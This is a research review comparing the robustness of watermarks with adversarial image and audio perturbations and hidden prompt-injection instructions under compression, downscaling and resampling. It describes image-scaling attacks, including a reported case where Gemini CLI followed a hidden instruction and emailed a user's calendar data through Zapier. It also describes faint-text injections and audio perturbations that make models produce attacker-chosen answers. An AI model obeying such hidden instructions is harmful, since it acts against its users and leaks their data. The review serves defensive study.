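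The resizing test is only a rough guide to ordinary preprocessing. It uses a new size each time and places the image on a blank canvas, whereas a model's software generally resizes a given image the same way every time. An attacker can prepare for a fixed resize, as Aichberger and colleagues did.

The newest model in the study, Qwen2.5-VL, was the most resistant. On MSCOCO, without any processing, perturbations computed on MiniGPT-4 worked on Qwen2.5-VL only 8% of the time, and those computed on its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, worked 13% of the time. The study includes no compression results for Qwen2.5-VL, and they would be hard to interpret because so few perturbations worked even without compression.

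### Changed captions

Some perturbations survive mild compression much better, but they are made for an easier task. *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents universal perturbations, each of which disrupts almost any picture. Computing them required access only to the vision encoder, the part of a model that turns an image into numbers for the language model. Several models share the same public encoder, so one perturbation can affect them all.

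The researchers added the perturbations to 5,000 pictures, again with a budget of 16 levels, and asked each model for a caption. An attack succeeded if an automatic measure judged the new caption different enough from the caption for the original picture. They then repeated the test with JPEG compression at quality 90, which is milder than quality 75:

| Model | Original picture, captioned twice | Perturbed | Perturbed, then compressed |
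|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 7% | 99% | 89% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 35% | 98% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 99% | 94% |
| LLaVA | 8% | 97% | 52% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9% | 95% | 49% |

The first column of percentages shows how often two captions of the same unaltered picture differed enough to count as a success. For MiniGPT-4 this happened about a third of the time, so its 90% success rate overstates the perturbation's effect.

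On InstructBLIP, compression lowered the success rate from 99.1% to 88.9%, a loss of about 10 percentage points. With the same distortion budget, the best of the older methods that Kim and colleagues adapted for comparison lost about 23 points, falling from 91.4% to 68.6%. This gives some support to the claim about properties, because watermark results also show that strength alone does not determine survival. But the experiment does not show that the same features protect watermarks and perturbations.

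A changed caption is weak evidence that an instruction could survive compression, because any sufficiently different caption counts as a success. If compression destroys half of a perturbation, the other half may still change the caption. An instruction succeeds only if the model produces one particular result, and in the tests by Chen and colleagues, a tool call with a single wrong argument counted as a failure. Changing a caption is therefore more like removing a watermark, while delivering an instruction is more like forging one, which proved much harder than removal with Tree-Ring.

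An attack with a more specific goal did much worse at the same JPEG setting. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), the success rate of images designed to make Qwen-VL answer harmful requests fell from 92% to 6% after JPEG compression at quality 90, and to 10% after resizing to nine-tenths of the original size. The two attacks used different models and methods, so their different goals may not explain the whole gap. Still, a perturbation's success at changing captions is a poor guide to whether a hidden instruction would survive the same compression.

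### Faint text and the price of invisibility

Text hidden in a picture also involves a trade-off, because models follow it less often when it is harder to see. Nagaraja and colleagues embedded instructions in photographs and sent them to GPT-4-turbo without any question from a user, so the hidden instruction was the only request. Conspicuous lettering succeeded 73 to 100% of the time, depending on the wording. In the most effective of their low-visibility designs, success fell from 64% to 52% and then to 18% as they brought the letters' colour closer to the background's. Two other ways of blending in the text never succeeded more than 25% of the time. When the researchers reduced conspicuous letters to a third of their size, average success fell from 38% to zero.

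Zhu found a similar pattern with faint text on LLaVA-Next-72B. The model gave the attacker's chosen breed 38% of the time with a budget of 8 levels, 65% with 16 and 77% with 32. Perturbations added to the original pictures never succeeded more than 6% of the time at the same budgets.

Watermarks also become less reliable as they become fainter, as PixelSeal did under JPEG compression in tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues. The text results follow the same pattern, so they support the claim about properties as far as strength is concerned. PixelSeal lost bits because compression damaged the mark, but Nagaraja and colleagues did not compress or resize their pictures as part of the test, so the fainter text probably failed because the model had trouble reading it.

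Success depends on what the hidden instruction says as well as on whether the model can read it. When Nagaraja and colleagues added words that referred to the objects in the picture, success rose from 41% to 64% with the colour of the letters unchanged. A watermark's payload has no such effect on its detector, which only has to decode it.

The claims about ranking and removal remain untested for this kind of text. The letter-size results suggest that shrinking a picture could make small text unreadable, but a model's accuracy may differ between text drawn small and text that software has shrunk and blurred. Zhu expects regenerating a picture or adding random noise to leave the letters' outlines partly intact, but did not test this.

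### Why the scores are hard to compare

Watermark studies usually report PSNR, which depends on the average change, while most perturbation studies limit the largest change to any pixel. Changing every pixel by 16 levels gives a PSNR of 24 dB, but adding lettering that changes only 1% of the pixels by that amount gives 44 dB. Many watermarks have a PSNR similar to the lettering's but can look very different, because the letters differ from their surroundings by the full 16 levels.

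On MSCOCO pictures, Yang and colleagues' perturbed images scored only 0.73 on structural similarity, where identical pictures score 1, though they describe their changes as subtle. Their perturbation was probably easier to see than most watermarks that survive JPEG at quality 75.

The models tested are also old. *Answer It or Not?* (October 2026) still tests its perturbations on BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. Many such models shrink every image to a small fixed size, such as 224 or 336 pixels per side, but newer commercial models often don't.

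Watermarks and perturbations also differ in access, because a watermark's designer knows which detector will read the mark. The closest match is therefore a perturbation tested on the model used to compute it. Even when tested this way, the perturbation by Yang and colleagues did far worse than a good watermark. After JPEG compression at quality 75, the perturbation worked on 13% of MSCOCO pictures, while the TrustMark-P detector found the much fainter TrustMark-P watermark in every picture that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested.

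## Instructions that appear only after downscaling

Resizing can destroy many faint signals, but one kind of hidden instruction depends on it, because the words appear only when software shrinks the picture.

Watermark benchmarks do not test for instructions that appear only after downscaling, because they start with a mark that the detector can already read. These instructions are unreadable until the image is downscaled, so a watermark's survival rate does not estimate how likely they are to appear.

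Forgery is the closest watermarking counterpart to an instruction that appears only after downscaling, but an exact counterpart would be an unmarked image that the detector accepts as marked only after downscaling.

### From changed labels to hidden text

Hiding content that appears only after downscaling began as an attack on image classifiers. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed that a picture of a sheep could turn into a picture of a wolf when software shrank it. Most classifiers of the time accepted only one image size, often 224 × 224 pixels, so nearly every picture needed resizing. The attack worked on the default resizing methods of three popular machine-learning frameworks.

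The researchers then tested commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud company) and Tencent, without being told how those services resized pictures. They altered 935 pictures of other things so that each would become a picture of a sheep when downscaled. The Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent services labelled all of them as sheep or goats. Microsoft's service tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and started fixing it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed solutions with the researchers.

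Xiao and colleagues contrast their attack with information hiding, the field that includes watermarking. In information hiding, the designer creates a code, often a secret one, and a matching program reads it from the complete file. In a scaling attack, the victim's resizing software does the decoding, and the classifier receives only the resized image. A watermark designer can improve both the embedder and the detector, but the attacker has to work with a resizing method that someone else chose.

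In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) explained why the attack works. (Three of them had earlier compared watermarking with machine learning in *Fraternal Twins*.) When some resizing methods shrink a picture a lot, they compute the result almost entirely from a small share of its pixels. In one of the paper's examples, only three of the nine pixels in a row affect the result. An attacker can therefore control what the model receives by changing those pixels, while leaving the rest of the picture looking the same. The researchers call this targeted aliasing.

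The attack therefore depends on the resizing method and the final size, not on the model, so a picture made for one pipeline may do nothing in another. The shrunken picture can be a perfect image of a wolf, in which case a classifier that answers "wolf" is correct about its input. Making the classifier resistant to adversarial perturbations would not help.

Watermark tests could still be informative about processing that happens before the resize. Xiao and colleagues expect cropping, blurring, rotation and colour changes to interfere with the attack if they come first, although an attacker who knows about these steps can often allow for them. JPEG compression would probably also interfere, since it discards fine detail like the attack's scattered single pixels.

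Researchers disagreed about how serious the problem was. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) calls these attacks "easily detected and easily defeated" and concludes that only some popular preprocessing methods are vulnerable by default. Quiring, Klein and colleagues also found resizing methods that already gave moderate protection. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021), however, combines the weakness in resizing with a search for adversarial perturbations and presents ways around existing defences. A perturbation can thus exploit the resizing step and the model together, which makes it harder to distinguish text that appears after shrinking from changes that no person could read.

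Quiring's doctoral thesis, *On the Security of Machine Learning Beyond the Feature Space* (2021), covers scaling attacks and the parallel with watermarking in separate chapters. Scaling attacks exploit the step that converts a file into the numbers a model uses, while the parallel with watermarking concerns the decision that follows.

Multimodal models can read text, so the picture that appears after downscaling can contain a written instruction, whereas an attack on a classifier can only substitute the wrong picture.

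### Demonstrations on deployed products

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, reports that the attack succeeded on products people use: Google's Gemini CLI (a command-line program), Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI product from another company.

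In the most serious demonstration, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, and the downscaled version contained an instruction for the model. The model followed it and used Zapier, a service that connects applications, to email data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

This leak depended on several conditions. The user had to upload the attacker's picture and had to have connected Zapier to the program. The program also had to run Zapier's actions without asking the user, which was the default for that connection. The program showed no preview of the shrunken picture, so the user could not notice the text. (Vertex AI Studio did display the picture, but at full size.) Finally, Trail of Bits had to work out beforehand how each product resized images.

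The automatic approval affects only the last stage, acting. If the program had asked for permission, the picture could have gone through the same pipeline and the model could have read the text without any data leaving the calendar.

Trail of Bits' post includes no response from Google or Genspark. The abstract of a later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), describes unauthorised tool use across Gemini, Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark. It also extends the work to audio transformations and other preprocessing steps.

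The calendar leak is good evidence that an instruction can appear, be legible to the model and cause harm in a deployed product. It doesn't show how often this happens. A video of the attack could show a method that always works or one success after many failures, and Trail of Bits doesn't report how many attempts it made or how many failed. Five of the six systems it names involve Google's services, which is a narrow sample of the industry for its claim that the problem is widespread. The post reports no case of criminals using the method.

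### How much shrinking the effect needs

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) report success rates for a related attack in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They paired 30 hidden instructions with 10 kinds of scene to make 300 pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, and they fixed this set before testing four commercial models on it.

Each model described every picture twice, once at full size and once after the researchers had shrunk it. In the same request, they also asked what text the model could see. Another model then compared the descriptions with the hidden instruction. An attempt counted as a success only if the instruction appeared in the description of the small version and not in that of the original.

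| Size after shrinking | Share of pixels left | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.6% | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 6.3% | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 19% | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 43% | 5.60% |

The models were similar at 64 pixels, ranging from 54% for Gemini-3-Flash to 63% for Qwen3.5-Plus, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in between. They differed much more at 128 pixels, ranging from 7% for Gemini-3-Flash to 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

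These rates measure reading, not obedience, because the models only had to describe the pictures. Some of the remaining 5 to 7% at the larger sizes may be chance, since a model can describe the same picture differently each time. A control that showed each model the 512-pixel version twice would have shown how much was chance.

The researchers present the 64-pixel condition as a stress test, and ordinary pipelines usually shrink images much less. Under Anthropic's and OpenAI's published sizing rules, Claude, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4.1 would all receive a 512 × 512 picture at full size. However, GPT-6 Astra's "low" setting shrinks a 1920 × 1080 screenshot almost as much as the 128-pixel condition does.

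The table does not establish a general limit on this kind of attack. Zhao, Ji and colleagues trained their picture generator on examples that worked at 64 pixels, so the other rows show how well pictures made for that size work at other sizes. Pictures made for 224 pixels might do better at 224. The table also cannot separate the effect of the amount of shrinking from that of the final size, because every picture started at 512 pixels. Nor does it set a limit for the Trail of Bits attacks, because those pictures were matched to each product's own resizing.

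The two attacks probably work in different ways. Trail of Bits, like Xiao and colleagues, relied on resizing software giving some pixels far more weight than others. In the pictures by Zhao, Ji and colleagues, the words seem to be coarse shapes within a busy texture, so shrinking removes the texture and leaves the shapes. If so, the instruction is already in the file before it is shrunk. Zhao, Ji and colleagues do not claim that people cannot see it.

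If that is right, survival matters again for this version of the attack, so watermark results become relevant. Watermarks embedded in coarse detail tend to withstand JPEG compression and moderate shrinking, and these shapes did too. In a separate test on an open model, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with JPEG compression at quality 75 and a different resizing filter, compared with 68% without these changes. This gives some support to the claim that the same properties help watermarks and injected signals survive. But no one could have predicted from watermark results that models would recognize the words at 64 pixels but not at 512.

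### Reading the text and acting on it

Zhao, Ji and colleagues also tested agents that operate a web browser. Each test page had one picture with a hidden instruction, some ordinary controls and ten elements that belonged to the attacker. They recorded whether the agent wrote out the hidden text and whether it did something relevant to the attacker's aim, such as using one of the attacker's elements.

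| | Gemini-3-Flash, baseline | Gemini-3-Flash, attack | GPT-4o, baseline | GPT-4o, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote out the hidden text | 37.33% | 67.67% | 12.67% | 30.33% |
| Took a relevant action | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.67% | 3.67% |
| Did both | 2.33% | 4.00% | 1.00% | 3.67% |

Gemini-3-Flash read the instructions 30 percentage points more often, but acted on them less than two points more often. In 300 cases, its relevant actions rose from 7 to 12 and GPT-4o's rose from 5 to 11, differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

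Dividing the bottom row by the top row gives how often an agent acted on the text once it had written it out. For Gemini-3-Flash this was about 6% both in the baseline and under attack. The attack made the text easier to find, but apparently didn't make the agent more likely to act on it once found. For GPT-4o the share rose from 8% to 12%, though the baseline figure is based on only three cases.

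This experiment has bigger problems as a test of downscaling. The page displayed the picture at its full 512 pixels, the size at which models were supposed to miss the text, and Gemini-3-Flash still found it two thirds of the time. This is probably largely because the task told the agents to look for hidden text. Ordinary users would not ask for that, so their agents might notice the text less often. The paper also does not define its baseline, which makes the increases hard to interpret.

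Models can act on such text more than 4% of the time once it is legible. Commercial models obeyed visible text far more often than that when Chen and colleagues adapted its wording to each model. The two experiments used different models, tasks and instructions, but the comparison suggests that when models rarely act on the text, the wording and the task can be as much the reason as the carrier.

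### Chameleon's higher success rate

In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report a much higher success rate of 84.5% across different amounts of shrinking, compared with 32.1% for static attacks. Their system repeatedly changes a picture in response to the target model's answers, which static attacks do not do.

The evidence for this comparison is weak. Both numbers are in the abstract, but the results section gives success rates of 87% and 91% for two versions of the system and no results for static attacks. The experiments used 20 pictures and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reported effort is also inconsistent. One version needed an average of 23.4 rounds to succeed but only 12.5 model calls per trial, although each round should require at least one call.

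It is also unclear what counted as success. Zeeshan and Satti report a second measure, how often the model gave an unintended classification or response, and its values are again exactly 87% and 91%. If the two measures are the same, any wrong or unexpected answer counted as a success, and that is far easier to achieve than making a model follow a particular instruction. Zeeshan and Satti give no rate for unaltered pictures, which Kim and colleagues used as the control in their caption tests.

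The average distances that Zeeshan and Satti report correspond to a PSNR of roughly 21 to 23 dB, or a typical change of about 18 to 22 levels per pixel. They describe these changes as imperceptible, but the watermarks that best survived JPEG compression in tests by Kazempourradi and colleagues were far fainter.

Most importantly for downscaling, Zeeshan and Satti do not report in *Chameleon* how the model responded to the altered pictures at their original size. The attack succeeded 86 to 92% of the time across the resizing methods they tried, which they take as a sign that it works across pipelines. But targeted aliasing depends on the resizing method, so such similar rates could equally mean that resizing had little to do with the effect. Strong visible noise might have confused the model at any size. *Chameleon* is therefore poor evidence that instructions appear after downscaling, and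 its 84.5% should not be compared with the 58.75% from Zhao, Ji and colleagues as if both measured the same thing.

### Older models and newer pipelines

All the models in these experiments predate GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, and two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are several generations old. Changes since then could have raised or lowered the risk. Newer Claude and GPT models accept larger images without shrinking them, so hidden text has fewer chances to appear. But newer models are also better at following text in images, so an instruction that does appear may be more likely to work.

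Trail of Bits points out that current systems can still be attacked even if the model accepts large images, when the application around it shrinks them first. It expects the attack to have more impact on phones and other small devices, where fixed image sizes are more common. It tested one phone product, Google Assistant, and left a wider study of such devices to future work.

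## Experiments on audio perturbations under compression and resampling

Researchers have tested compression as a defence against adversarial audio since 2018, first on speech recognisers and later on language models that respond to recordings. Early results suggested that ordinary compression removes adversarial perturbations, but Roh and colleagues later found that some survive it almost intact.

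### Speech recognisers

Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *ADAGIO*, altered 100 recordings so that the speech recogniser DeepSpeech would transcribe them as other sentences. They made five versions of each recording, each with its own target sentence. DeepSpeech transcribed 92.45% of these versions exactly as targeted, but none of them after compression with either MP3 or the speech codec AMR.

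A single wrong letter counted as a failure, so this result does not mean that compression removed the perturbations completely. Das and colleagues also measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. After MP3 compression, it was 40% for the original recordings and 78% for the altered ones, so what remained of the perturbations still caused transcription errors, though it no longer produced the intended transcript.

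MP3 compression looked much less effective in *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues, 2020), where the perturbations only had to cause mistakes. The character error rate was 18% for the original recordings, 62% for the altered ones, and 57% for the altered ones after heavy MP3 compression. The five-point drop probably understates how much of the perturbation MP3 removed, because compression causes errors of its own. On original recordings with faint random noise added instead, MP3 raised the error rate from 19% to 29%.

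The two experiments used different recognisers and attacks, but compression did far more damage to the attack that had to produce an exact output, as it did with images.

In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026), neural codecs protected speech recognisers from adversarial perturbations better than MP3 or Opus did. The perturbations raised the word error rate of OpenAI's Whisper from 5% to 38%. At similar, very low bitrates, MP3 and Opus reduced it to 19 or 20%, and three neural codecs reduced it to between 9 and 11%. On another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, MP3 and Opus did more harm than the attack, raising the error rate from 10% to about 17%.

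The attacker in that test knew nothing about the codec. When Prescott and colleagues let the attacker prepare for it, a standard method made little progress, so the neural codecs seemed very protective. But a method that modelled the codec's rounding more closely caused many more errors. Das and colleagues had excluded attackers who prepare for compression because they considered such attacks too slow and likely to fail, so their 0% figure applies only to attackers who do not expect compression.

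### Noise aimed at audio language models

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, made short noises that caused Qwen2-Audio, an open audio language model, to answer with an exact phrase. They had full access to the model, and the noises worked every time. They then processed one of these noises in ways that they had not allowed for when making it. They tested both the original file and a phone recording of the noise played through a laptop speaker:

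| Processing | Original file | Phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps | 50% | 0% |
| EnCodec, 1.5 to 12 kbps | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction, full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Noise reduction, three-quarters strength or less | 100% | 100% |

EnCodec, a neural codec, was the most effective defence tested. The evidence is thin, since each figure comes from ten outputs for one noise and one target phrase.

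The phone recording and the file both worked every time before processing, but the processed recording failed in cases where the file often succeeded. Playing the noise aloud had apparently left it little margin for further distortion. Two signals may therefore have very different chances of surviving compression even if both always work before it.

The noise was also the model's entire input, with no speech alongside it, so it has no signal-to-noise ratio to compare with a watermark's. Sadasivan and colleagues warn that an attacker who knew about EnCodec could probably prepare for it, as they themselves had done for shifts in time. Shifted noise kept working only if they had allowed for shifts when making it.

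Compression also weakened fainter perturbations. *Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a denial-of-service attack that alters speech so that a model keeps generating until it reaches its length limit, which wastes computing power. The attack worked on 83 to 87% of recordings across three open models, again with full access to each, but MP3 compression weakened it. The changes were as small as the smallest that Prescott and colleagues tested, and at that size altered speech scored 4.63 on PESQ, against 4.64 for the original. By that measure, they were probably fainter than most audio watermarks, including several that survive MP3 easily. However, the attack was meant to prolong the model's output rather than give it an instruction.

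### Perturbations shaped by a codec

Codecs preserve some parts of a sound better than others, so whether a perturbation survives depends on which parts it changes. Roh and colleagues reasoned that a neural codec's internal representation gives more weight to the parts that codecs preserve, so they perturbed that representation and then converted the result back into an ordinary audio file.

To find out whether this helped, they compared these perturbations with others added directly to the waveform. Both kinds had the same signal-to-noise ratio of about 5.8 dB, and the researchers optimised both in the same way, with simulated Opus compression. The test used 50 pairs of a spoken banking request and a harmful response that the attacker wanted from Qwen2-Audio. An attempt succeeded only if the model's answer contained the attacker's exact words:

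| Compression | Changes in the codec's representation | Changes in the waveform |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 128 kbps | 88% | 26% |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 32 kbps | 50% | 16% |
| Opus, 16 kbps | 10% | 2% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 88% | 24% |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 8% | 10% |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 2% | 0% |

The codec-shaped perturbations succeeded 88% of the time both without compression and after Opus compression at 128 kbps. They also withstood MP3 at the same bitrate, although the researchers had not optimised them for it. Lossy compression therefore does not reliably remove hidden instructions from audio. Their advantage disappeared at low MP3 bitrates, however, and Opus at 16 kbps stopped most attempts.

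Roh and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two columns comes from where the perturbation lies, not from how they optimised it. The success rates alone do not establish this. The waveform perturbations succeeded 22 to 26% of the time at every Opus bitrate from 64 to 192 kbps. If compression were the main reason for these low rates, they should have risen with the bitrate. The researchers do not report how often the waveform perturbations worked without compression, so these may have been worse at controlling the model even before compression.

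Roh and colleagues provide better evidence of a difference in survival by directly comparing each perturbation's signal before and after Opus compression. Within each frequency band, Opus preserved both kinds of perturbation about equally well. The codec-shaped kind survived better overall because more of it lay in the bands that Opus preserves best.

However, position alone was not enough for a perturbation to survive low-bitrate compression. In another task, the researchers also made codec-shaped perturbations without simulating compression. These always worked on uncompressed files but never after Opus compression at 32 kbps or below, where perturbations made with simulated compression succeeded up to 60% of the time.

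The effect also appeared with other neural codecs. Versions based on Mimi and DAC each worked on 7 of 19 recordings before compression, and on 7 and 6 respectively after Opus compression at 64 kbps. The EnCodec version controlled the model on all 19 before compression, so a signal's ability to survive compression is separate from its ability to control a model.

### Different results on different models

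AAC produced the most uneven results. On the banking task, it reduced the success rate from 88% to at most 2% for Qwen2-Audio and from 44% to 0% for Audio Flamingo 3, but from 82% to between 54% and 66% for Qwen2.5-Omni, depending on the bitrate.

To look for the cause, Roh and colleagues measured how far the perturbation shifted each Qwen model's internal representation of a recording, and then how far AAC shifted it again. At 64 kbps, the second shift was 14% as large as the first for Qwen2-Audio and 9% as large for Qwen2.5-Omni. AAC's effect was small in both models, yet Qwen2-Audio almost never gave the attacker's answer, while Qwen2.5-Omni gave it more than half the time. The researchers suggest that attacks fail once the ratio exceeds about 9%, but two models are too few to establish a general threshold.

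AAC does not generally protect Qwen2-Audio either. On two other tasks, which used different recordings and shorter target answers, the model gave the attacker's answer more than 80% of the time after AAC compression at 96 kbps or higher.

Perturbations made for one of the three models did not work on the others unless the researchers optimised them again. Cheng and colleagues' denial-of-service attack transferred slightly better, working on 7 to 13% of recordings when they moved a perturbation to another model.

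These experiments used only open audio language models, so the results do not show how often such perturbations would work on a commercial voice assistant, with or without compression.

### How audible the signals were

At 5.8 dB, the recording is only about four times as powerful as everything the attack added or distorted. Relative to its recording, an AudioSeal watermark is roughly 140 times weaker than the attack's changes. The table compares typical results for speech, using a form of signal-to-noise ratio that ignores overall loudness. The figures for CRAW, a recent watermark designed to survive neural codecs, come from *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026). Those for the other watermarks come from Brulec and colleagues.

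| Signal | Signal-to-noise ratio | PESQ |
|---|---|---|
| WavMark | 33.7 dB | 4.26 |
| AudioSeal | 27.2 dB | 4.48 |
| CRAW | 18.3 dB | 3.99 |
| DeltaMark | 8.8 dB | 3.32 |
| Codec-shaped perturbation | 5.9 dB | 1.69 |

The perturbation is clearly the most audible of the five, although the speech remains easy to understand. A listener would probably notice the poor sound quality but not recognise it as a hidden instruction, so the experiment tests unrecognised signals more than faint ones.

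Some of the distortion in the codec-shaped signals probably comes from EnCodec's own conversion of the sound, as it does with DeltaMark. The waveform perturbations involved no such conversion, so their 5.8 dB reflects only the perturbation. The codec-shaped signals may therefore have been weaker than the waveform perturbations in the comparison by Roh and colleagues, even though the noise levels matched.

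Making the perturbation less audible also made it less effective. The mildest version that Roh and colleagues tested had an average PESQ of 2.63. On the banking task, its success rate on Qwen2-Audio was 58% without compression and zero after Opus at 16 kbps. The strongest version, with a PESQ of 1.33, succeeded 92% of the time without compression and 36% after it. Fainter watermarks are also less robust, which supports the claim about properties.

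Roh and colleagues argue that a perturbation with a PESQ near 4 could not survive compression, because it would have to lie in the parts of the sound that codecs discard. The CRAW watermark shows that this does not hold for all hidden signals. It has a PESQ of 3.99, and its detector still recognised it almost perfectly after EnCodec compression at 6 kbps. But that detector was trained to find the watermark, so the argument may still hold for perturbations.

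### Comparison with audio watermarks

Watermarks and perturbations both appear to survive compression better when they are embedded in a codec's own representation. DeltaMark, which Brulec and colleagues embed there, outlasted AudioSeal under repeated EnCodec compression. Wu, Huang and Toda (2026) report a similar advantage for their own watermark, NeuMark, which spreads its bits across a neural codec's representation. After EnCodec compression at 6 kbps, the detector read 98% of NeuMark's bits correctly, compared with 61% for AudioSeal and 50%, or chance, for WavMark.

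This match is loose because the advantage appears under different kinds of compression. Watermarking studies find it under neural codecs, but marks in the waveform generally survive MP3 and AAC just as well or better. Roh and colleagues found the advantage for perturbations under Opus and MP3, and they did not test a neural codec. The watermark results support the general idea that a signal lasts longer in the parts of the audio that a codec preserves, but they would not have predicted a large gap under MP3.

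The clearest mismatch comes from comparing DeltaMark with the codec-shaped perturbations. Both consist of changes to EnCodec's representation of speech, and both are fairly strong. For DeltaMark, success in this table means that the detector found the mark and read all 16 bits. For the perturbation, it means that the model gave the attacker's exact words in the banking task:

| Compression | DeltaMark | Perturbation, Qwen2-Audio | Perturbation, Qwen2.5-Omni |
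|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 88% | 82% |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 97% | 8% | Not reported |
| AAC, 64 kbps | 97% | 2% | 54% |

Here the success rates without compression are known, so the losses are due to MP3 and AAC. A developer who relied on DeltaMark's results would have expected the perturbations to survive both. The same compression leaves the watermark readable but makes the perturbation useless on one of the models, which counts against the claim about removal.

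MP3 and AAC are about equally harmless to these watermarks, but on Qwen2-Audio, AAC at 128 kbps stopped nearly all the perturbations while MP3 at 128 kbps stopped none. This also counts against the claim about ranking. In both fields, however, results depend on the codec. The neural codec WavTokenizer left every watermark that Wu and colleagues tested, including NeuMark, at or near chance.

Optimising against compression also seems to work better for watermarks than for hidden instructions. CRAW hides its mark in the spectrogram, not in a codec's representation. Chernin and Fetaya started from an older design that almost always failed after EnCodec compression, and trained it on a wider range of distortions, which included one neural codec but not EnCodec. Detection after EnCodec became almost perfect, although the sound quality fell until they made further changes. Roh and colleagues also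 optimised their waveform perturbations against compression, but these never succeeded more than 26% of the time. Training changed CRAW's detector as well as its mark, whereas the attacker could not change the model.

Watermark scores are poor predictors here mainly because the outcome of an injection also depends on which model processes the audio. A watermark is always read by its own detector, so a benchmark can give one score for each combination of watermark and codec. No single watermark score for AAC could have predicted both 2% and 54%. Roh and colleagues optimised a separate perturbation for each model, so the difference may also come partly from the signals, which a watermark benchmark cannot capture either.

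The success of hidden instructions can vary for reasons unrelated to whether they survive compression. When Qwen2-Audio judged job interviews, hidden instructions succeeded 92% of the time with English recordings and 29% of the time with Mandarin ones, before any compression. The task instructions were in English in both cases. The effect of a hidden instruction may depend on what else is in the audio.

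### Resampling

Very little research isolates the effect of resampling on audio perturbations. Among these studies, only Sadasivan and colleagues report direct figures, which cover one noise, one target phrase and one model. The original file still worked every time after they raised or lowered its sample rate by 20%, but never after they raised it by 40% or lowered it by 40% or more. The phone recording failed after every change.

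These figures are hard to interpret because the paper does not say whether the sound was converted back to 16 kHz, the rate the model expects. If it was, raising the rate by 40% should have been almost harmless, since a higher rate can represent everything in the original. The complete failure suggests that the model instead received the noise at a different speed and pitch.

The comparison with watermarks depends on whether the resampling by Sadasivan and colleagues also changed the audio's speed. Chernin and Fetaya found that five of six watermarks remained almost perfectly detectable after conversion to 8 kHz and back. If Sadasivan and colleagues converted their audio the same way, their noise was much more fragile than most watermarks. But Wu and colleagues found that speed changes of up to 20% reduced detection of AudioSeal and WavMark to chance. If the resampling also changed the speed,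 the noise survived a type of change that makes both watermarks undetectable.

Cheng and colleagues expect resampling to weaken their attack in much the same way as MP3 does, but give no measurements.

Roh and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on resampling. They saved their altered recordings at 24 kHz, and the models received them at 16 kHz, so every successful attempt survived resampling as well as any compression. The researchers had accounted for this resampling when they optimised the perturbations, much as Aichberger and colleagues prepared their images for a known resize. Because every recording was resampled in the same way, the experiment cannot show how many attempts failed because of it, or what an unexpected sample rate would have done.

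## Whether defences carry over from one field to the other

A developer who wants to protect a multimodal model could borrow from watermarking by processing every upload with a method known to erase watermarks, or by adopting techniques built to protect watermark detectors. Published tests give some indirect support for processing uploads to defend against faint perturbations, but almost none for doing so to defend against text. The techniques that protect detectors mostly address a different threat, an attacker who sends many queries.

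### Purification methods tested on watermarks

The purification methods tested on watermarks work in different ways. DiffPure adds random noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. DISCO recomputes each pixel with a network trained to produce clean pictures. DIP, which comes from image restoration, fits an untrained network to a single picture and keeps the network's output.

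In the WARP benchmark, DIP and DISCO were both far more effective against watermarks than DiffPure. Abud and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that such networks overwrite fine detail, where many watermarks are embedded. General restoration networks, which sharpen or denoise pictures, also removed some marks but did worse than tools built to remove watermarks. A developer who does not know what signal to expect can use only the general tools.

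The damage also depended on picture size. Purification made an average of 17% of the watermark bits wrong on the smallest pictures in WARP, but only 9% on the largest. For regeneration, the share of wrong bits fell proportionally much less, from 37% to 31%. When the watermark detector shrinks a picture, it undoes some small pixel changes but cannot restore content that a generative model has replaced. These figures may not apply to a multimodal model that receives a large picture at full size, because it doesn't shrink the picture.

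Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, had more success with diffusion purification, the method that DiffPure uses. They applied it to 100 marked pictures for each watermark, with three amounts of noise. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a detector gives a random marked picture a higher score than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The sizes in this table are converted from their distance measure, assuming colour pictures of 256 × 256 pixels:

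| Watermark | Typical change per pixel | AUROC, light purification | AUROC, medium | AUROC, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RivaGAN | 2.4 levels | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
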